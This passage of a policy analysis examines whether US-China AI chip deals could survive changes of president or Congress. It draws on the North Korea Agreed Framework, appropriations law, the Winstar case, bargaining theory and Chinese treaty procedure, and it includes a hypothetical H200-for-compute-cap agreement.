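The obvious objection to blaming American politics is that North Korea cheated, and the charge had substance. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant at Yongbyon, although that doesn't show how far the enrichment program had got by 2002. Any American president who discovered the program would have had to respond.

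North Korea blamed the United States for the collapse and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), cited the oil cutoff when it left the treaty. But the enrichment work had started before the cutoff, so the cutoff can't explain that work.

The change of president better explains how Washington responded. Clinton had faced a similar suspicion in 1998, when American intelligence thought an underground site might hide a reactor. He negotiated a visit and kept sending oil, and in May 1999 the inspectors found empty tunnels. Bush's officials had stronger evidence, but some of them also wanted to end the deal. *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* quotes John Bolton, then a senior arms control official, as later calling the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". Bush could have demanded an end to enrichment while still paying for oil to keep the plutonium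 plants closed. After he stopped the oil, North Korea claimed to have reprocessed 8,000 fuel rods stored since 1994.

Congress's yearly votes had a smaller role. They made American deliveries unreliable for years and gave North Korea a grievance, but they did not end the deal. The money was still available in the spring of 2002, when Bush refused to certify that North Korea was complying but waived the certification requirement so that $95 million could go to KEDO.

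An implementing law would have made oil deliveries to North Korea more regular. It probably would not have saved the agreement, because any Congress willing to guarantee the oil would also have let the president stop deliveries if North Korea built nuclear bombs another way.

### Paying for more than one year

The Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, and most appropriations last a year. If Congress does nothing, a chip ban therefore continues, but promised payments stop. Opponents can often end the payments without repealing anything, by leaving a line out of a spending bill that the president can't realistically veto.

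Congress can avoid the yearly vote by appropriating the whole sum at the start. In March 2024 it provided $7.1 billion over twenty years for Palau, Micronesia and the Marshall Islands, which give the United States exclusive military access to their territory. It had learned from an earlier agreement with Palau, which was signed in 2010 but not fully funded until 2018. A later Congress could cancel the money only by passing a law.

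A president may also refuse to spend what Congress has provided. In August 2025 Trump announced that he would withhold $4.9 billion in foreign aid, so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before Congress had to act. The Supreme Court let him withhold about $4 billion of it while the case continued. A president could easily do the same with money for inspectors in China.

### United States v. Winstar

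If a later law breaks the government's promise, a court may order the government to pay. In the early 1980s high interest rates ruined hundreds of American savings banks. Federal regulators lacked the money to pay off all the depositors, so they persuaded investors and healthier banks to take over failing ones. The failing banks owed more than their assets were worth. To attract buyers, the regulators let each buyer count the difference, as "goodwill", toward the capital the law required it to hold, for up to 40 years.

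In 1989 Congress ended this treatment, which left many of the banks with too little capital. Regulators seized two of the three banks in the *Winstar* case. The Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 in 1996 that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages, though the 1989 law remained valid. In the lead opinion, Justice David Souter explained that the regulators had promised to bear the loss if the rules changed, not to keep the rules the same. The government can therefore owe money for a broken promise even though one Congress can't bind the next.

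The doctrine would help a chip supplier only if the supplier had a contract with the government. An export license is not a contract, and Commerce Department rules allow officials to revoke one without notice. In the closest precedent, Mitchell Arms had permits to import semi-automatic rifles from Yugoslavia when the government banned such imports in 1989. An appeals court held in 1993 that the company had no property right that entitled it to compensation for the lost sales.

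A Commerce Department contract promising to cover Nvidia's losses if the law changed would need authorization from Congress, because officials generally can't make an open-ended promise to pay without an appropriation. Even with that authorization, the government could argue that it had changed the law as a lawmaker for the whole country rather than as a party to the contract. That defense succeeded in *Horowitz v. United States* (1925). A merchant had bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, and another federal agency delayed its delivery by placing an embargo on silk shipments. The price of silk fell while he waited, and he recovered nothing. The defense failed in *Winstar*, partly because the 1989 law was aimed at the promises themselves. A general ban on chip exports would look more like the silk embargo than a law canceling one company's deal would.

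A Chinese buyer would have an even weaker claim, because its contract would be with Nvidia. A foreign company can sue in the federal claims court only if its home country lets Americans sue its government, and the court can't hear claims that depend on a treaty.

In any case, the claims court could not make the Commerce Department license the chips. It awards money, and the process is slow. Glendale Federal, the bank in *Winstar* that regulators didn't seize, won about $381 million in a judgment that an appeals court upheld in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the law. After a similar delay, compensation for H200s lost in 2029 would arrive in 2044, too late to be of much use to a Chinese laboratory, and it would probably go to Nvidia rather than the laboratory.

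### An illustration: 400,000 chips for a cap

The agreement below is invented, and its figures are assumptions. Trump and Xi sign it in the spring of 2028, on these terms:

- The Commerce Department licenses 400,000 H200s for named Chinese companies, 10,000 a month from July 2028 to October 2031. This is less than half of the nearly 900,000 that the January 2026 volume cap would allow.
- China forbids any training run above 10²⁶ operations and admits a joint team of inspectors.
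- The United States pays $50 million a year toward the inspections.

By the inauguration on 20 January 2029, China has received six shipments, or 60,000 chips, and expects another 340,000.

In one version, the United States carries out its side of the agreement using the president's existing powers and yearly appropriations. In the other, Congress has passed an implementing law that lets the president stop shipments for only 90 days unless Congress extends the ban, the same kind of limit that would protect H200 sales. The law requires the government to issue the export licenses as long as inspectors report that China is keeping to the compute cap. It also appropriates $200 million at the start, enough for four years of inspections.

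Trump has to leave office in January 2029, so the second row assumes a successor who supports the agreement.

| Who opposes the agreement in January 2029 | Without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| The new president | Licenses stop that day, and 340,000 chips never arrive | Shipments stop for 90 days, about 30,000 chips arrive late, and supply resumes |
| The new Congress | Licenses continue, but Congress can stop the inspection money in its next spending bill | Licenses and inspections continue unless two thirds of each chamber vote for repeal |
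| Both | Licenses stop that day, and Congress can also ban future sales if 60 senators end debate | Shipments stop for 90 days, and for good only if 60 senators end debate |

A hostile Congress can threaten the chip shipments in the second row without blocking them. Unless a law funds the inspectors in advance, Congress can let their money run out, and nobody can confirm that China is keeping to the cap. The president then has to either send chips without verification or end the agreement himself. If the law provides four years of funding upfront, Congress can't force that choice without passing another law.

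Even if the president and Congress both oppose the agreement, a filibuster could force the licenses to resume in April, but the Commerce Department might find reasons to delay them. If a lawsuit took 18 months, 180,000 chips would be late. By late 2031 the H200 would be about seven years old, so a delayed chip would be worth much less to its buyer.

A contract for damages would add little. Suppose Congress repeals the law, the 340,000 undelivered chips were to sell for $30,000 each, and Nvidia finds other customers at $28,000:

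340,000 × $30,000 = $10.2 billion in lost Chinese orders

340,000 × $2,000 = $680 million in damages

Because Nvidia resold the chips, it could recover only its own loss, about 7 percent of the value of the orders. Paying that much would do little to deter a Congress determined to end the sales.

China would probably abandon the cap if the shipments stopped, and it would keep the 60,000 chips it had already received. At 40 percent of their top speed, these could exceed the limit in about seven weeks:

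10²⁶ ÷ (60,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.2 million seconds, or 49 days

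## What China can rely on, and what binds China

The hypothetical deal over 400,000 chips began with terms that both presidents had already accepted. A floor statute would also change which terms they could agree on, because Chinese negotiators would know what the president has no power to give.

### Bargaining with tied hands

A negotiator who can't give way sometimes gets a better deal than one who can. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained this with a man who wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If the seller knows that, he won't believe the buyer's refusal to pay more than $16,000. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. A price of $17,000 would now cost him:

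$17,000 + $5,000 = $22,000

That is more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

Schelling thought the same logic applied to American diplomacy. If the president is free to accept any terms, foreign governments may hold out because they expect him to concede rather than end the talks. If a law limits what he can accept, and Congress clearly won't change it in time, they can see that his position is firm.

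The bet is weak because the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. With a statute, the third party is Congress, which Beijing can lobby. If the statute is temporary, China can also wait for it to expire. An 18-month ban on Blackwell sales would bind Trump in talks that had to finish in 2027, but China could prolong the talks until the summer of 2028.

Both governments can also publicly rule out what the other needs, in which case they may fail to agree even though some compromise would have suited them both. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, describes diplomacy as a two-level game in which leaders bargain with a foreign government and, at home, with the legislators, officials and interest groups whose support they need. He calls the agreements that would get enough support at home a government's "win-set". A small win-set gives a negotiator an excuse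 to refuse concessions, but the two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

### A worked example: inspections for H200s

Suppose the United States offers China a fixed number of H200 licenses in return for inspections of Chinese data centers. The president would accept 20 sites or more, and Beijing would allow up to 60. Suppose also that the two sides settle halfway between the fewest sites the president can accept and the most Beijing will allow. Congress then sets a legal minimum number of sites.

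| Legal minimum | Sites the two sides could agree on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 to 60 | 40 sites |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | 50 sites |
| 56 | 56 to 60 | 58 sites |
| 64 | None | No deal |

If the law sets a minimum of 56, the United States gets 18 more sites than it would without a law. Raising the minimum to 64 leaves both sides with nothing.

Congress would have to choose the minimum without knowing Beijing's limit. Suppose it thinks the limit is equally likely to be 50, 60 or 70 sites. A minimum of 50 always leaves room for a deal, at 50, 55 or 60 sites. A minimum of 60 produces deals at 60 or 65 sites in two cases and no deal in the third. The average American gain, counting only sites beyond the 20 that the president needs, is:

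Minimum of 50: (30 + 35 + 40) ÷ 3 = 35

Minimum of 60: (0 + 40 + 45) ÷ 3 ≈ 28

The cautious minimum does better here. Beijing's limit could also fall after the law passes. If Huawei's chips improved, China would offer fewer inspections in return for H200s. A minimum that Congress chose well in 2027 might then block every deal in 2030.

### Promises that Beijing believes

The example so far assumes that Beijing expects to receive all the chips. If it thinks the next president will cancel half the licenses, it might allow inspections at only 30 sites. The two sides would then settle on 25 sites if there were no legal minimum, but a minimum of 40 would prevent a deal. A law that guaranteed the licenses could bring Beijing's limit back toward 60, and with the same minimum of 40, the two sides would then agree on 50.

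Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that when a government regularly involves its legislature in negotiations, other countries learn what the legislature will support and have more reason to expect the government to keep its promises. Part of her evidence came from the European Union, where countries whose parliaments had an organized role in EU bargaining, such as Denmark, tended to carry out EU rules more reliably.

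Her argument supports having Congress vote to approve what the United States will supply. It offers less support for the 2026 chip bills, which involve Congress only in refusing things to China. Those bills would make American refusals more believable, but not American promises. If Beijing already doubts those promises, a tougher minimum could eliminate the few deals it would still accept.

In Putnam's main example, a promise lasted because people at home wanted it. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, President Jimmy Carter promised to free American oil prices from government controls by the end of 1980. Congress had blocked this, but some of Carter's economic officials favored it, and American negotiators preparing for the summit invited foreign governments to press the United States harder on oil imports. In April 1979 Carter used his own authority to begin lifting the controls gradually, with prices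 due to reach world levels by October 1981. He lost the 1980 election, and Ronald Reagan, who disliked price controls anyway, removed the rest in January 1981.

The promise to free oil prices survived a change of president without a law protecting it. A promise to sell chips to China would have fewer supporters in the next administration. Nvidia would want the sales, but a president who opposed them could cancel the licenses and gain popularity by doing so.

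### How Beijing reads American politics

Chinese officials have long dealt with American promises that later presidents interpreted differently. In a joint communiqué of August 1982, the Reagan administration said it intended to reduce arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Ten years later George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. In 1994 Congress declared that the arms sales section of the Taiwan Relations Act takes precedence over communiqués. China still expects the United States to keep its promises. In May 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman called honoring earlier administrations' commitments on Taiwan a "due international obligation", according to Global Times' *Senior Chinese officials meet US delegation; China, US step up high-level engagements* (2026).

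Beijing has nevertheless put most of its effort into one president. In March, a spokesman for China's legislature called diplomacy between heads of state the "irreplaceable" driver of relations, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Signals Stability in US Ties Before Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). When Trump landed in Shenzhen in November, Xi Jinping met him at the airport, breaking nearly five decades of precedent. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* cites Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing attributes the latest chip curbs to divisions inside the administration and therefore wants to stay close to Trump himself. But Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned against "excessive illusions" about what summits can change.

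Courting the president makes sense while he controls nearly all chip licenses, but it would achieve less once Congress had settled some licensing questions by law. Beijing has tried to deter Congress from doing so with threats. In April 2026 China's Commerce Ministry said it would watch the progress of the MATCH Act and other export control bills and take "resolute and necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies (Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests*, 2026). On 17 November it threatened countermeasures against the new rule on overseas data centers, which it said ran counter to understandings between the two presidents (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*).

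A week later, however, the ministry extended its suspension of a ban on mineral exports to the United States. Beijing probably held back because it wanted to preserve the truce, since it had acted against the United States on other occasions. On 5 August it tightened export controls on drones and drone parts bound for the United States, with immediate effect, and announced countermeasures against seven American organizations. Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026) presents these steps as a response to American restrictions on goods from cotton to chips.

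With Democrats about to take over Congress, the Chinese embassy plans to court both parties. Qiu Wenxing, its deputy chief of mission, told a Washington think tank on 3 December that Chinese diplomats would visit newly elected members to explain why the two countries should be friendly. Lianhe Zaobao's *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*, which draws on the South China Morning Post's reporting, adds that he had no preference to express about American elections but expected the country's checks and balances to bring new challenges. He also criticized the habit of treating every tough measure against China as correct. World Journal's *美國會就職前 中駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 重申4條紅線* reports that Qiu named AI safety among the subjects on which the two governments should coordinate more closely.

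Chinese state bodies and organizations linked to them already spend heavily on influence in the United States. They paid registered agents there $73.6 million in 2025, according to UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress*.

The embassy is approaching the third party directly, as Schelling's seller would. It will probably struggle to get a chip ban repealed, because few senators want to defend voting with the Chinese embassy. But if the final law contains an 18-month ban, Beijing will need only 41 senators to block a renewal.

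### Who ratifies treaties in China

Under China's constitution, the State Council (the cabinet) concludes treaties with other governments. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the full legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify the important ones. The president then ratifies them in line with its decision. A 1990 law on treaty procedure lists the kinds of agreement that need this approval, including political, border, and extradition treaties, and agreements that conflict with Chinese laws. The State Council can approve many other agreements itself.

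An AI agreement that let foreign inspectors examine training data might conflict with Chinese laws on data and state secrets, so the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would probably have to ratify it. The current truce did not need the committee's vote.

Chinese law formally makes it harder for a leader to abandon a treaty than it is in the United States, but this probably does little to restrain China's leaders. Under the 1990 law, a treaty must be ended by the same procedure used to make it, so the Standing Committee would have to approve withdrawal from any treaty it had ratified. American presidents claim they can withdraw without the Senate's approval. However, the Communist Party leads both the Chinese government and the legislature, and the Standing Committee seldom refuses what the leadership proposes. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 and has never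 ratified it, but few people think this is because the Standing Committee would have voted against it.

This makes it difficult for a Chinese negotiator to use the legislature as an excuse for refusing a concession, as an American can. It also limits the assurance that ratification gives other countries. Under a 1984 treaty with Britain, which China's legislature approved the following year, Hong Kong was to keep its own system for 50 years after its return to China in 1997. In 2017, with 30 years left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the treaty no longer had any practical significance. Britain says China has broken its promises on Hong Kong, which Beijing denies.

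### What the 2020 Export Control Law leaves to officials

China's Export Control Law, which the Standing Committee passed in October 2020, gives officials at least as much discretion as the American act does. Government departments list the controlled items and decide on licenses. With the State Council's approval, they can control an unlisted item for up to two years at a time, or ban exports of a controlled item to a particular country or buyer. Article 48 allows China to take reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls to harm China's security or interests.

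The law has no numerical thresholds like those in AI OVERWATCH, and officials can lift a restriction without first notifying the legislature. The Commerce Ministry therefore needed only to issue a notice to ban exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in December 2024, and another to suspend the ban in November 2025. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a Washington research organization, said that the latest extension of the suspension, to 27 January 2027, does not eliminate the controls. Exporters still need licenses, and a separate ban on supplying the American military remains in force.

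An American negotiator who wants lasting access to these minerals has the same problem as a Chinese company that wants H200s. In both cases, access depends on officials choosing not to use a power they still have. China could pass a law guaranteeing the supplies, but the Communist Party, which controls the legislature, could change that law whenever it liked.

### One leader for a long time

Xi has led the Communist Party since 2012, and in 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on China's presidency. Trump has to leave office in January 2029, while Xi, who is 73, could still be in power. That gives Xi one good reason to keep a promise, because if he breaks it, he may himself have to deal with American retaliation years later.

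But a leader who stays in office can still change his mind, and no Chinese court or opposition party could stop him. In January 2020 China agreed to increase its purchases of American goods and services by a total of $200 billion above 2017 levels over two years. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the additional $200 billion. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, but Xi was in power throughout.

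Long tenure also makes a handover harder to plan for. Both governments know when the next US president will take office, but neither knows when China will have a new leader or who it will be. If the new leader relied on different supporters, China would be more likely to break its promises, as was the case for the alliances that Leeds, Mattes and Vogel studied.

### Rare earths against chips

Governments can also keep an agreement because each fears what the other would do if it stopped. This works when the loss from retaliation is greater than the gain from breaking the agreement. Suppose a truce is worth 10 units a month to a president, and breaking it would bring him 100 units at once. With 24 months left in office, he would lose more than he gained:

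24 × 10 = 240

With six months left, he would lose only 60 units, so he might break the truce. A president who cared about what happened after he left would count later months too. His successor would have 48 months ahead and 480 units to lose, so fear of retaliation could preserve the truce through a change of president. That fear would not be enough if the successor valued the truce at only 2 units a month, because he would then lose just 96.

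Chips and minerals give both governments something serious to lose. China produced 99 percent of the world's primary gallium and about 80 percent of its natural graphite in 2025, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But China lacks computing power. Khawam reports that at a conference in January 2026, Alibaba's top AI scientist gave Chinese companies at most a 20 percent chance of leading the world in AI within five years and named this shortage as the main reason.

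Beijing's retaliation has already carried over from one American president to the next. It banned the minerals in December 2024 in response to Joe Biden's chip controls, and Trump inherited the ban the following month. In April 2025, after Trump announced new tariffs, China also put controls on seven rare earths, which helped push Washington to back down. When the administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales that July, a concession that no American law guaranteed, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the decision as part of a deal over rare earth magnets.

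Retaliation is a poor way to settle disputes over what the two sides agreed. Beijing said the November rule on overseas data centers violated an understanding between the presidents, but the White House's published list of truce terms doesn't mention such data centers. On 25 November, a day after China extended its suspension of the mineral ban, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China over excess manufacturing capacity. China reserved the right to respond, according to Voice of America. If each government believes it is answering the other's breach, the dispute can escalate even though neither wanted to end the truce.

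The balance will also change as each side becomes less dependent on the other. Washington is looking for minerals elsewhere. Wei Shaojun, a Chinese semiconductor industry official quoted by Khawam, said that China was importing Nvidia's chips "to catch up better" and eventually perhaps take the lead. If China succeeds, the United States will no longer be able to protect its interests by threatening to cut off chips.

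Retaliation is also less effective for enforcing AI safety commitments, because the US government may never learn of a secret training run, whereas an American manufacturer soon notices when gallium stops arriving. Even if the government does find out, cutting off chips won't undo the training.

### When a law removes something the president could trade

Suppose Congress enacts the Blackwell ban, and China then stops gallium exports and demands Blackwell chips, which the president can no longer license. China might settle for something the president can still offer, such as lower tariffs, more H200 licenses or a longer suspension of the Affiliates Rule. The ban would have saved the United States from a larger concession. Or China might refuse and keep withholding gallium, and the stalemate would hurt American factories.

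The chips' value in a negotiation depends on how badly China wants them. Chinese officials have discouraged companies from buying even the H200, which suggests China can wait. But Chris McGuire, a former American AI policy official, thinks this refusal is "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", according to Khawam. If he is right, Beijing would give up something for Blackwell chips, but the ban would prevent the president from negotiating over how much.

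The ban would also keep later presidents from threatening to cut off chip sales. Without the ban, a president could allow sales of Blackwell chips in monthly batches and stop them if China refused an inspection. Losing this threat matters little under Trump, who says he doesn't want to sell the chips anyway, but it would matter more under a president trying to negotiate a verified limit on AI training.

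A dispute over a statute is harder to end than one over a regulation. In the truce, each side could suspend rules that its own officials had issued. If China reinstated its mineral ban in response to the defense bill, the president could not suspend the chip ban in return. He would have to offer another concession, persuade Congress to amend a law it had just passed, or decline to enforce it.

However, the bills would give the president a new bargaining tool, the power over servicing in the MATCH Act text that Eastland describes. A president could permit maintenance of Chinese factories' machines only while China supplied minerals. This could be more useful than selling chips, because a delivered chip keeps working without further permission.

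### Members of Congress who want talks as well as controls

On 18 September 2026, a week before the Washington summit, 29 House Democrats asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in a letter for sustained talks with China on AI risks. Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led the letter, and Greg Casar, a sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, signed it. *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China* (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, 2026) lists four aims: shared safety standards and red lines, a standing channel for AI emergencies, measures against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between American and Chinese researchers.

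That announcement doesn't mention chip controls. But the three lead signatories serve on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which had approved AI OVERWATCH in January with only two votes against. Nearly all the committee's Democrats who took part had therefore supported tighter chip controls eight months before their leaders asked for talks. They seem to see no conflict between the controls and the talks, and for the letter's aims they are probably right. China has its own reasons to want a warning of an AI accident, so a president shouldn't need to offer Blackwell chips to get one.

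Inspections of Chinese data centers would be harder to ask for. Beijing would want something in return, and the letter's signatories will have more influence over what the president can offer once Democrats take control of the House in January.
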